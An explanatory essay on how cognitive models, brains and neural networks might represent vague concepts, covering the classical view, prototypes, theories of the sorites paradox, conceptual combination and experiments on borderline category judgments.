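# Concepts with fuzzy boundaries: how cognitive models, brains and AI systems represent them

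## What the question asks, and the ideas it rests on

A concept is a mental representation that people use to sort things into kinds and to think about them. A concept's category is everything the concept applies to, so the category of FURNITURE (capitals mark a concept rather than the word for it) contains all chairs, tables and beds. Many everyday concepts have no obvious boundary. A chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but a bookend is hard to place. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty college students to make 540 judgments of this kind, and to make them all again in a second session. The students agreed about chairs and cucumbers, but they disagreed with one another about bookends and other middling items, and often contradicted their own earlier answers about them.

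A bookend is a borderline case of furniture because the concept neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. Borderline status is easy to confuse with low typicality. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be, and it varies even among clear members. For example, people judge an apple a more typical fruit than a plum, though both are clearly fruits.

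Cognitive scientists have traditionally modelled thinking as applying rules to symbols, much as a computer program works on its data. It is not obvious that rules and symbols can represent a borderline case like the bookend. Brains and artificial neural networks (computer systems made of many simple connected units, which learn from examples) carry information in a form that looks quite different, as patterns of activity across many units. The two questions are therefore whether classical, rule-based models can represent concepts with fuzzy boundaries at all, and whether brains and AI systems represent them in the same way.

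Some philosophers would object to treating concepts as mental representations. They take a concept to be an ability, such as telling cats from other things, or an abstract object, a meaning that many minds can share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the representational view is the default in cognitive science. It also best fits the question of what form a concept takes in a brain or a machine.

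### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

A word or concept is vague if it has borderline cases, and ambiguous if it has several meanings, as when "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Most words are both, which makes vagueness and ambiguity easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean someone's offspring of any age or only an immature one. A speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but the second meaning is still vague. A speaker who uses "child" to mean "person under eighteen" departs from its literal meaning, which intention alone can't change.

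The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness, however, treats it as a special form of ambiguity, in which the competing meanings are very close together. "Tall" might mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", and so on through many similar meanings. Each of these meanings has a sharp boundary, so on this account the blur comes from the lack of a settled choice among them.

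Ignorance can also look like vagueness. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to people who only look at him, until his mother calculates his body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and finds that it exceeds 30, the usual cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a relative borderline case, because it is borderline relative to one way of checking. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. The standard example is a man 1.8 metres tall, because measuring him to the millimetre does not help anyone decide whether he is tall. A minority of philosophers hold that even here a sharp boundary exists, but people cannot know where it is. Much of this position's appeal comes from the sorites paradox, in which many small, seemingly harmless steps lead from a clear case of a vague word to an absurd one.

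The students may have had trouble with bookends because they lacked some knowledge about furniture, or because there was nothing further to know. We cannot tell which from their answers alone.

### What "classical" covers

Writers on concepts often speak of "the classical view" as if it were one doctrine. It bundles together three claims, which can come apart.

The definition claim is that a concept is a list of conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, illustrate it with the concept of a square, which is a closed figure, has four sides, has sides of equal length, and has equal angles. Every square meets all four conditions, and any figure that meets all four is a square. The conditions have to be essential and not merely true of every member. Even if no bachelor ever wore a wedding band, not wearing one would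 not be part of what makes someone a bachelor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces the approach back to Socrates, who tested proposed accounts of piety and courage by looking for counterexamples. The approach survives wherever people need decisions that others can check. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury that could convict a defendant of receiving stolen goods only if it was sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew this.

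The boundary claim is that a concept divides all things sharply into members and non-members, with nothing left over.

The symbol claim is about thinking more generally, and holds that thought uses discrete symbols combined by rules, as in a formal language. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, she can conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. On the symbolic account, her beliefs contain the symbols DAVE, CATHY, BEN and TALLER in a certain arrangement, and the inference depends on that arrangement. The same idea explains why anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", since the two sentences have the same parts in different places. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce the subject.

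All three claims are true of the concept of an even number. It has a definition (a whole number divisible by two), every whole number clearly is or isn't even, and the concept enters into proofs as a symbol. Philosophers called conceptual atomists think that most concepts expressed by single words are symbols with no definition, which get their meaning from their relation to things in the world. Suppose TALL is such a symbol. It can still combine with DAVE to form the thought that Dave is tall. If its relation to the world leaves it undecided whether men of 1.8 metres are tall, it also has borderline cases. The symbol claim is then true of TALL, but the definition and boundary claims are false. TALL is still a discrete symbol, either present in a thought or absent from it, even though the set of people it applies to has a blurred boundary.

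Other combinations are possible. "Immature offspring" is a reasonable definition of "child", with two conditions, but "immature" is vague, so the concept is vague too. Conversely, a rule that puts an object in class A if it has at least two of three given features draws a sharp line, but it is not a classical definition because no single feature is necessary. (One could call "having at least two of the three" a single necessary condition, but then almost anything would count as a definition.) A device without symbols can also satisfy the other two claims. A coin sorter that accepts a coin only if it is narrow enough for one slot and heavy enough to tip one lever applies two necessary conditions and gives a definite result each time, but it contains nothing that could recombine into a new thought.

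Despite this, evidence against one claim is regularly treated as evidence against the whole bundle. An introductory text, Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, reports findings much like those about bookends and argues that such items should be very rare if categories were well defined. Smith and Medin had already identified a gap in this argument. Many educated people are unsure whether a tomato is a fruit. They may have an incomplete definition of fruit, or they may have two, a technical one that the tomato meets because it has seeds and an everyday one that it fails because of its place in meals. Either way, a definition can exist even though the person hesitates. Typicality is even weaker evidence against definitions. Hampton, who has spent his career defending prototypes against definitions, points out that a crime with an exact legal definition also has more and less typical instances.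 Critics can fairly complain that definitions do not explain typicality, but definitions do not rule it out.

Hampton's own work provides more direct evidence. People agree that a chair is a type of furniture and that a child's car seat is a type of chair, but they typically deny that a car seat is furniture. If concepts were definitions, and the conditions for being furniture were among the conditions for being a chair, anything that was a chair would also be furniture. The pattern counts against definitions, or at least against definitions that nest in this way. It does not bear on the boundary claim, because people could be firm in all three answers.

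### Prototypes and exemplars

The best-known alternative to treating concepts as definitions is the proposal that a concept contains a prototype, a summary of the typical features of its category. For furniture, these might include being found in homes, being movable, and providing comfort. On this view, a person compares a new object with the summary, giving more weight to the more important features, and accepts it if the resemblance is strong enough. No particular feature is required. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues developed the idea for everyday categories in the 1970s, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the things we call games share a family resemblance but no common essence. An earlier experiment had suggested that people also form prototypes of abstract shapes. Michael Posner and Steven Keele made distorted versions of a random pattern of nine dots and trained people to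 classify only the distortions. In a later test, people easily classified the original pattern, which they had never seen.

That result could mean that people had formed a summary, but a person who had only memorised the distorted patterns would also find the original familiar, because it resembles all of them. This second explanation relies on exemplars, which are stored memories of particular members of a category. On this account, someone's concept of a spoon might consist of a few remembered spoons, including a metal one and a wooden one, and a new object is a spoon if it is similar enough to those. Such a concept contains no summary, whereas a definition or a prototype is a single description meant to cover the whole category.

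Both accounts rest on similarity, which comes in degrees, so they fit naturally with graded membership, the idea that things belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. They do not require graded membership, though, because if a person's threshold for "similar enough" never changed, a prototype would give a category a boundary as sharp as a definition does. Both accounts are also compatible with the symbol claim, since a discrete symbol FURNITURE could serve as a label through which the mind reaches a prototype or a set of memories.

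Many researchers now think there is no need to choose between the accounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts describes one representation that gives the thinker access to "a diverse store of information", and people draw on different parts of it on different occasions. The store also includes causal knowledge. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, although a quick comparison with a raccoon prototype would classify it as a raccoon. The philosopher Edouard Machery concludes, more drastically, that the stored items are too different from one another for "concept" to be a useful scientific term. On the more common view the term is still useful, but evidence that people use prototypes in one task no longer shows what they use in another.

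### Encodings and levels

An encoding is the physical or numerical form in which a brain or a network carries information. The number seven can be encoded as "7", as "VII", or as a pattern of voltages in a computer. Brains often seem to use population codes, in which the joint activity of many neurons carries the information and no single neuron is enough.

Suppose three imaginary neurons fire at 40, 10 and 30 pulses per second when a person sees a chair, at 30, 20 and 10 for a bookend, and at 5, 40 and 10 for a cucumber. The third neuron fires at the same rate for the bookend and the cucumber, so distinguishing them requires the other neurons' rates. Each set of rates can be written as a list, or vector, such as (40, 10, 30) for the chair, which is also a point in a three-dimensional space. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their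 rates. The bookend is about 24 units from the chair and 32 from the cucumber, while the chair and the cucumber are 50 apart, so this code places the bookend between them.

We can't conclude from these firing rates alone that this brain has a fuzzy concept of furniture. Suppose a fourth neuron responds to the first neuron's rate minus the second's, which gives 30 for the chair, 10 for the bookend and −35 for the cucumber. If it fires at full strength whenever the difference is above zero, the bookend counts as furniture just as much as the chair does. If its firing grows smoothly with the difference, the bookend counts as furniture only weakly. The three original neurons behave identically in both cases, so whether the boundary is sharp depends on how the rest of the system uses their activity.

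Artificial networks also store words and images as vectors, called embeddings, usually with hundreds or thousands of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses small examples to show why these vectors, which can look like the opposite of symbols, may still have symbolic structure. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), adding them gives (2.6, 1.5) for "dogs jump". Addition ignores order, so by this method "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. But if the network first combines each word's vector with another vector for its role, such as subject or object, the sum keeps track of who chases whom. A list of continuous numbers can thus carry a discrete, rule-governed structure, so finding vectors in a brain or a machine does not by itself refute the symbol claim.

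The three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) help show where two systems differ. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is their physical form. Marr's example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describes briefly. The register computes addition, which follows laws such as that order doesn't change the total. Its procedure might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Its physical form is wires and transistors. A shopkeeper adding with pencil and paper could share the register's computation and procedure but not its physical form.

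Suppose a person and a language model (a network trained to predict text) both accept bookends as furniture six times out of ten. On this item they match at the computational level. They may still differ at the algorithmic level, if the person compares the bookend with a prototype while the model relies on which words tend to appear near "bookend" in written text. They also differ in implementation, since one is made of neurons and the other runs on chips. Encodings involve both of the last two levels, because which items get similar lists of numbers is algorithmic, while whether those numbers are firing rates or entries in a chip's memory is implementation.

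The meaning of a conclusion about symbols also depends on the level it applies to. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now combine ideas and produce new sentences in ways that once seemed to require symbols, so these abilities no longer show that human minds use symbols at the algorithmic level. They still think symbolic systems are useful at the computational level, for describing the problems that people and networks solve. Their argument removes a reason to believe in mental symbols but doesn't show that there are none, and they allow that a network might work by implementing a symbolic system.

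Marr's scheme is a convenience, and researchers have also used others. Marr and Poggio had earlier distinguished four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) objects that "implementation" lumps together a system's internal causal structure, the functions it serves in a living organism, and the organism's dealings with its environment. The objection has some force when comparing brains with AI systems, because a brain and a chip differ in all three respects, and these differences may not all matter to concepts in the same way.

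## Arguments about whether rules and symbols can have blurred edges

The oldest reason for doubting that strict rules can handle vague words is the sorites paradox. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the name comes from *soros*, the Greek for a heap. If one grain of wheat is not a heap, and a single extra grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either. The version for "tall", going from 200 cm down to 100 cm in steps of one millimetre, has 1,001 premises:

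- Premise 1: a man of 200 cm is tall.
- Premise 2: if a man of 200 cm is tall, then a man of 199.9 cm is tall.
- Premise 3: if a man of 199.9 cm is tall, then a man of 199.8 cm is tall.
- And so on, down to premise 1,001: if a man of 100.1 cm is tall, then a man of 100 cm is tall.

If a man of 200 cm is tall, and one millimetre never makes the difference between tall and not tall, then a man of 100 cm is tall. The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and applies it a thousand times. The same reasoning also works upwards. If a man of 100 cm is not tall, and one millimetre never makes the difference, then a man of 200 cm is not tall.

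One general premise can replace the thousand conditional ones: if a man is tall, a man one millimetre shorter is also tall. This is hard to deny, because doing so seems to commit us to an exact height below which a man is no longer tall.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, concluded that logic does not apply to vague words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) recounts. This would be a serious problem for the claim that thinking consists of applying logic-like rules to symbols, because the rules would fail for vague symbols and therefore for most of what people think about. Most later philosophers have kept the logic and looked for a faulty premise in the paradox.

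### Which premise to give up

Suppose men 180 cm or taller are clearly tall, men 170 cm or shorter are clearly not tall, and men in between are borderline.

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, believe in a sharp but unknowable boundary. They reject exactly one of the conditional premises. If the last tall height is 176.3 cm, the premise that carries tallness from there to 176.2 cm is false. Williamson argues that nobody can find the line because knowledge needs a margin for error. Our grasp of "tall" is inexact, so we can know that a man is tall only if men very slightly shorter are also tall. The man of 176.3 cm fails that test, so anyone who calls him tall is right only by luck. Epistemicism keeps classical logic unchanged and counts the claim that a sharp boundary exists as true.

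On Williamson's account, the position of the line depends on how speakers use the word, in a pattern too large for anyone to survey. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, finds this hard to believe. Scots and New Zealanders may well differ over who is tall. If all English speakers share one line, at least one of the two countries is systematically mistaken. If each country has its own line, the same question arises for smaller and smaller groups within it, until every speaker has a private exact line. Still, epistemicists need not claim that the mind stores the line. Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that a person could use a prototype built from typical cases as an imperfect guide to a category whose exact extent lies outside the head.

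Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's work of the 1970s, attribute vagueness to an unsettled choice, much like the account of vagueness as a form of ambiguity. They deny that there is a hidden line and treat any cut-off for "tall" between 170 and 180 cm as acceptable. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A man of 190 cm is tall" is therefore true, while "a man of 174 cm is tall" is neither true nor false, since he is tall on a cut-off of 172 cm but not on one of 178 cm. The conditional premises in the borderline region are also neither true nor false, because each fails on just one cut-off. The general premise, however, is false, because on every cut-off one of the conditionals fails.

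According to supervaluationism, it is true that some height is the shortest that counts as tall, but it is not true of any particular height that it is the shortest. Supervaluationists accept this odd result, and say that "tall" would have a sharp boundary only if this were true of a particular height. A mind that used "tall" in this way would have to store the two ends of the borderline region and the principle that anyone taller than a tall person is tall, but not each individual cut-off.

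Others have replaced "true" and "false" with degrees of truth. The best-known version is Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 fuzzy set theory, which gives graded membership a mathematical form. On the simplest scale for our example, the degree rises in a straight line from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 180 cm, so each millimetre adds 0.01 and a man of 174 cm is tall to degree 0.4. Under a common rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if the second half of a conditional is less true than the first, the conditional falls short of full truth by the difference. Nine hundred of the conditional premises are then completely true, and the hundred in the borderline region are true to degree 0.99.

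One diagnosis is that the argument does not establish its conclusion because those hundred premises are slightly less than true. Kenton Machina proposed another in 1976, that the reasoning itself is invalid. He counted an argument as valid only if its conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise. Modus ponens can fail this test. If a man of 179 cm is tall to degree 0.9, and the conditional linking him to a man of 178.9 cm is true to degree 0.99, the conclusion that the shorter man is tall is true only to degree 0.89. Each use of modus ponens lowers the degree of truth by 0.01, so a hundred uses lower it from 1 to 0.

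To represent "tall", a mind would need to store only two heights and a formula. For "furniture", it would need a way to turn many features into one number, and it is not obvious what that number would mean. The psychologists Osherson and Smith, who criticize fuzzy accounts, have asked what could justify a degree of membership of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton replies that a scholar living before thermometers could have raised the same objection to exact temperatures. A different objection seems harder to answer. One of any two unequal numbers is larger, but if two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, neither may be redder than the other.

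Mark Sainsbury thought that these attempts to describe vagueness all wrongly assume that classifying means drawing lines. *Concepts Without Boundaries* (Sainsbury, 1990) gives the example of a colour spectrum printed in a book, which has obvious bands of red, yellow and green but no edges between them, and which people use without difficulty. On this view, concepts work more like magnets than pigeon-holes. Some objects cling firmly to one pole, some to another, and some are pulled towards several without attaching to any. A mind would therefore store clear examples of a concept and of its contraries, such as tall men and short men, together with a sense of similarity.

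Sainsbury answers the sorites paradox by distinguishing what a concept does not require from what it forbids. A paint shop may put red tubes on one shelf and yellow tubes on another, even though the yellowest "red" and the reddest "yellow" look the same. The concept of red neither requires the shop to put the division there nor forbids it. The general premise of the sorites is appealing because we confuse not having to draw a line with not being allowed to. Nothing obliges us to separate two men whose heights differ by a millimetre, so we conclude that we must never separate them. One can still ask which is the last man we are obliged to call tall. Sainsbury replies that "obliged" has no boundary either. This may be right, but Sainsbury left the logic behind it for others to work out.

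If the general premise isn't true, why does it look so obviously true? The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that people confuse it with the weaker claim that two neighbouring cases deserve the same label when we consider them side by side. A person who judges the cases in order must switch labels at some point, but then becomes inclined to relabel the last few cases as well, so the person never seems to be at a boundary. Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, places the switch in moments of inattention. Observers in this model never change their verdict between two successive moments of watching, but they can change it across a gap in their watching.

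### "Tall and not tall"

Theories differ on how true it is to say that a man of 174 cm is tall and not tall. If "he is tall" is true to degree 0.4, then "he is not tall" is true to degree 0.6. Zadeh's minimum rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, 0.4. A rival rule multiplies them, giving 0.24. Supervaluationists count the description as simply false, because every cut-off puts him on one side or the other. Experiments are needed to find out what people actually say about such sentences, but logicians have generally wanted contradictions to be false, and the minimum rule makes this one as true as the statement that the man is tall.

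The problem arises because the rule computes the answer from the two numbers alone. Someone who is tall to degree 0.4 and rich to degree 0.6 is "tall and rich" to degree 0.4, which is not absurd. But the rule gives the same 0.4 for "tall and not tall", because it does not account for the fact that those two exclude each other while "tall" and "rich" do not. Similarly, if John and James are both 174 cm, the rule makes it true to degree 0.4 that John is tall and James is not.

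A theory can use degrees of truth without making contradictions partly true. In *Prototype theory and compositionality*, Kamp and Partee (1995) derived degrees from supervaluation by taking the degree to which a man is tall to be the share of acceptable cut-offs on which he counts as tall. If the acceptable cut-offs run from 170 to 180 cm, a man of 174 cm counts as tall on four tenths of them, so he is tall to degree 0.4. No cut-off makes him both tall and not tall, so the contradiction gets degree 0.

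### Vagueness about what is vague

Degrees of truth replace the single height at which tallness stops with two exact heights, one where a man stops being completely tall and one where he stops being tall to any degree. If a man of 180 cm is tall to degree 1 and a man of 179.9 cm only to degree 0.99, complete tallness ends at a precise point that no speaker recognises. The borderline region in supervaluationism has the same two edges. It is unclear not only which men are tall but also which are borderline, a phenomenon philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

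Sainsbury's example is a child growing up. It is absurd to suppose that one heartbeat ends childhood, and just as absurd to suppose that one heartbeat ends *definite* childhood and begins the borderline stage. A theorist could add zones for borderline cases of borderline cases, but Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since however many zones there are, the outermost line still separates the perfectly clear cases from the rest.

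Hampton considers two kinds of curve that might soften the edges. One approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so there is no point at which complete membership begins. But then everything belongs to every category a little, and a mountain, being at least a physical object, is furniture to some minute degree. The other curve does reach 1 but flattens out on the way, so on our numbers a man of 179.9 cm would be tall to degree 0.9998. The step almost vanishes, but there is still an exact height at which complete tallness begins. Hampton adds that the ends of the region shift from person to person and from occasion to occasion. Sainsbury had considered a similar proposal and objected that the loose talk about shifting curves, rather than the mathematics, then really describes the word.

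A precise curve relating height to degree of tallness is a problem as an account of what "tall" means, because it implies that speakers make distinctions they don't make. It is less of a problem as an account of what goes on in someone's head, because any mechanism is in some definite state at each moment. An artificial network that maps height to a number between 0 and 1 also computes an exact function, so higher-order vagueness is no reason to prefer networks to rules.

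### Why anyone wants symbols

The best-known case for mental symbols is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which they attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units that do not operate on structured symbols. They argued that someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like this, and the obvious reason is that the two sentences consist of the same parts.

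Thought seems to follow the same pattern as language, called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If shared parts explain this pattern in sentences, then thoughts have parts too, and each part must contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. That would also explain much everyday inference, such as concluding that a brown cow is brown and is a cow.

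Connectionists have tried to show that networks can be systematic too. *Systematicity* reports simulations in which two widely used kinds of network generalised less well than people did, but a third kind, built to represent relations, overcame the limit. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for such successes. If a network is systematic because it implements a system of structured symbols, it is a way of building symbols rather than an alternative to them. The more capable networks that Griffiths and colleagues point to weaken the inference from systematic behaviour to mental symbols, but not the requirement that concepts combine, which causes trouble for prototypes.

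### Pet fish

A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Osherson and Smith used cases like this in 1981 to argue that prototypes do not combine as fuzzy set theory requires. If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.3 as a fish, the minimum rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish and the product rule gives it 0.21, but its score should be higher than 0.7.

Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested whether others shared their intuition by having three groups of twenty people rate 48 pictures on a ten-point scale. One group rated how well each picture exemplified an adjective, another a noun, and the third the combination. For pictures like that of a brown apple, where the adjective counts against the noun, the mean rating was 6.93 for the adjective ("brown"), 3.54 for the noun ("apple") and 8.52 for the combination ("brown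 apple"). Taking the minimum of the first two ratings would predict 3.54 for the combination, and even the maximum would predict only 6.93. They had expected the minimum rule to work when the adjective says little about the noun, as "sliced" does about apples, but there too the combination scored 1.4 points above the minimum.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore later argued that concepts are not prototypes, because concepts must combine and prototypes do not combine in the right way.

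Kamp and Partee blamed much of the problem on fuzzy logic, but acknowledged that supervaluation does not solve all of it. However the words are made precise, anything that counts as a striped apple also counts as an apple, so nothing can be a striped apple to a higher degree than it is an apple. Separating typicality from membership does help. A guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, so it is fully a pet fish, and no rule for combining degrees of membership gets this wrong. Smith and Osherson's subjects were rating typicality, which on this view needs a separate account.

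Hampton thinks the separation goes too far. Kamp and Partee's account needs an order among borderline cases, which determines which ones become members first as the cut-off moves. For "tall", the order is height. For "fruit", people rank tomatoes and avocados ahead of pumpkins and olives, and that order is hard to explain without similarity to typical fruit, which a prototype supplies.

In Hampton's threshold model, similarity to the prototype determines both typicality and membership, but through different functions. Hampton illustrates this with eˣ, which grows without limit, and eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which never exceeds 1. When x goes from 4 to 6, the first rises from about 55 to about 403, but the second rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. Similarly, a robin can be a much more typical bird than a penguin even though both are fully birds. When Hampton plotted McCloskey and Glucksberg's judgments for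 482 items, the proportion of people who accepted an item as a category member rose with its typicality along a curve shaped roughly like the second function, flat at both ends.

The model also handles contradictions. On any single occasion a person has one prototype and one threshold, and an item cannot be both above and below that threshold, so "tall and not tall" is false each time, although the threshold may move between occasions. Hampton suggests that people understand "pet fish" by merging the two sets of features and settling the conflicts. The typical pet is a warm, furry animal kept at home, and the typical fish is a cold, slimy one found in the sea, so the merged prototype has the body of a fish and the home of a pet. This fits guppies, but it gives up the principle that a concept contributes the same thing to every combination. In *Typicality and Compositionality*, Hampton and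 Jönsson acknowledge that this approach assumes concepts are not strictly compositional. Fodor finds that unacceptable, while Hampton thinks the evidence shows it. In one of Hampton's experiments, only 60 percent of people classed mushrooms as vegetables and nobody classed them as fruit, yet everyone put them under "fruits or vegetables".

*Granica i centrum* (Gemel, 2020) explains and amends Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a geometric version of prototype theory. In this theory, things are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour. Each concept has a prototype and covers the region closer to it than to any rival prototype. If the space uses ordinary straight-line distance, these regions are convex, so anything lying between two members is also a member. According to the theory, the mind stores only the prototypes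 and a measure of distance. If the prototype for SHORT is 164 cm and the one for TALL is 186 cm, TALL begins at the midpoint, 175 cm.

That line is sharp even though no definition sets it. Igor Douven and colleagues showed in 2013 how to blur it by letting each concept have a range of equally good prototypes. If the best examples of short men run from 160 to 168 cm and those of tall men from 180 to 192 cm, the midpoint can fall anywhere from 170 to 180 cm, depending on which pair one compares, and the heights in that range are borderline. Gemel objects that this range also has exact ends, and adds a threshold of cognitive sensitivity to account for their vagueness.

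Gemel also defends the geometry against Osherson and Smith, who thought that it makes typicality and membership the same. It requires only that something closer to the prototype be *at least* as much a member, so a sparrow and an ostrich can both be birds to degree 1. A more serious objection is that some concepts may not fit into a space at all. Hampton cites work in which a similarity model without spatial dimensions fitted some kinds of concept better.

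### Can a symbol without a definition be vague?

Prototype theorists have answers to objections about how concepts combine, but those answers have drawbacks. Symbolic theorists face the opposite objection, that discrete symbols cannot represent borderline cases.

The objection that discrete symbols cannot be vague confuses a symbol with what it stands for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of "Everest", someone descending from the summit a millimetre at a time never reaches a point where the mountain clearly ends. On the supervaluationist view, this is because nobody has decided exactly which portion of the earth the name picks out. The name itself is not blurred, since a sentence either contains it or does not, and it follows the ordinary rules of grammar. If TALL is a symbol without a definition, as conceptual atomists like Fodor would have it, it can still be vague in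 the way "Everest" is, because people's use of it leaves several classes of men as equally good candidates for what it stands for.

Sainsbury's preferred way of stating meanings suits symbols with blurred edges. Sainsbury would begin explaining "red" by saying that the word is true of something if and only if that thing is red. This is not very informative, but it describes a vague word accurately by using the same word, without setting a sharp boundary.

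The reply is weaker on the rules, the other half of the symbol claim. Sainsbury admits that we do not know which logic applies to vague words, or even whether every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. If the ordinary rules apply to TALL and one millimetre never matters, we can reason step by step from a clearly tall man to the conclusion that a man of 100 cm is tall. A believer in symbols has to reject the premise about the millimetre, as epistemicists and supervaluationists do. Epistemicists keep all of classical logic, while supervaluationists keep most of it but lose some familiar methods, such as proof by contradiction, once the language contains a word like "definitely".

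An undefined symbol also explains very little by itself. The symbol TALL doesn't explain why people hesitate over a man of 174 cm but not one of 190 cm, so something else in the mind has to do the recognising. Fodor accepted that this could be a prototype. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that exact rules can produce graded behaviour if several rules act at once or noise affects which one is applied. But a theory with both an undefined symbol and a prototype predicts the same hesitations as a theory in which the prototype is the concept. The two theories differ only on whether the thought that Dave is tall contains the symbol or the prototype, so observing people's hesitations can't show which theory is right.

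Vagueness therefore affects the three classical claims very differently. It counts directly against the claim that concepts have sharp boundaries, unless epistemicists are right that such boundaries exist but can't be known. It counts against a definition only if the definition's terms are sharper than the word defined, and "immature offspring" is no sharper than "child". It counts against symbols only if a representation must be as blurred as the thing it represents. The name "Everest" is a counterexample, because it is a discrete symbol for a mountain with no sharp edge.

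None of this shows that minds contain symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument depends on how systematic thought is, which they acknowledge is an empirical matter when they say they are "prepared to bet" on the systematicity of animals without language. No pattern of answers could reveal where the epistemicist's line falls, because its position is supposed to be unknowable. Most theories of vagueness are about when a statement is true, and they leave open what happens in the person who makes it. In Hampton's example, 60 percent of a group say that chess is a sport. A firm majority may disagree with a firm minority, or every member may be unsure and would say yes six times in ten. Both possibilities are compatible with every theory described here, and asking the same people again, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, is the way to tell which is right.

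## How people judge borderline cases

In experiments on everyday categories, psychologists usually ask people either how good an example of fruit an olive is (typicality) or whether an olive is a fruit (membership). Only answers about membership can reveal a borderline case, but the typicality experiments came first and did the most to turn psychologists against the view that concepts are definitions.

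### How good an example?

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) asked 209 American students to rate items in ten categories, including fruit, furniture, sport and weapon, from 1 for a very good example of the category to 7 for a very poor one. Each category had 50 to 60 items. To explain the task, she asked the students to imagine a true red and then an orangish red, and told them that dogs vary in the same way, so that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so.

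Rosch randomly split the students into two halves and compared their average ratings. In every category the averages correlated at .97 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Averages over a hundred people are steady even when the people differ a good deal, so this figure is weaker evidence of agreement than writers often take it to be. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, the averages of two groups of about a hundred raters will correlate at .97 even if individual raters correlate with one another at only about .24. The students did agree about the best examples, with 95 percent of them giving the top item a rating of 1 in nine of the ten categories. They may have disagreed much more about lower-rated items.

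The scale also did not separate poor members from non-members, because the instructions reserved 7 for items that fit the category very badly or did not belong to it. In a smaller study two years earlier, Rosch's raters gave apples an average of 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2 (reported in Laurence and Margolis, 1999, *Concepts and Cognitive Science*). An average like 6.2 could come from people who consider olives fruit but poor examples of it, or from people who doubt that they are fruit.

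People confirm that a typical fruit such as an apple is a fruit faster, and with fewer mistakes, than they do for an atypical one such as a pomegranate. Rosch and Mervis (1975) had people list the properties of various items and found that the typical members of a category shared the most properties with other members. Getting the name of a colour in advance made people quicker to see that two good examples of the colour matched, but slower to see that two poor examples did. Rosch found a similar effect with the names of categories such as fruit.

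If people sorted things by checking a definition, every member of a category would pass the same test, so there would be no reason to expect people to judge typical members faster than atypical ones. Smith and Medin considered rescuing this view by supposing that atypical items have more features and therefore take longer to check. Laurence and Margolis reply that people should then also take longer to judge that a chicken is not a fish than that a robin is not a fish, but they don't.

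### The same question twice

In the experiment with the bookends, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked thirty students to judge membership for 540 pairs of item and category. Another 24 people rated the same pairs for typicality, and ten more looked for pairs that merely overlap. The published results cover the 492 pairs that none of the ten picked out. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of them and found that 324, about two thirds, had a share of yes answers between 5 and 95 percent. The lists deliberately included many doubtful items, so this proportion doesn't apply to ordinary things in general. An earlier experiment of Hampton's, described in the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, also found no gap between members and non-members. People just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils but narrowly excluded sponges.

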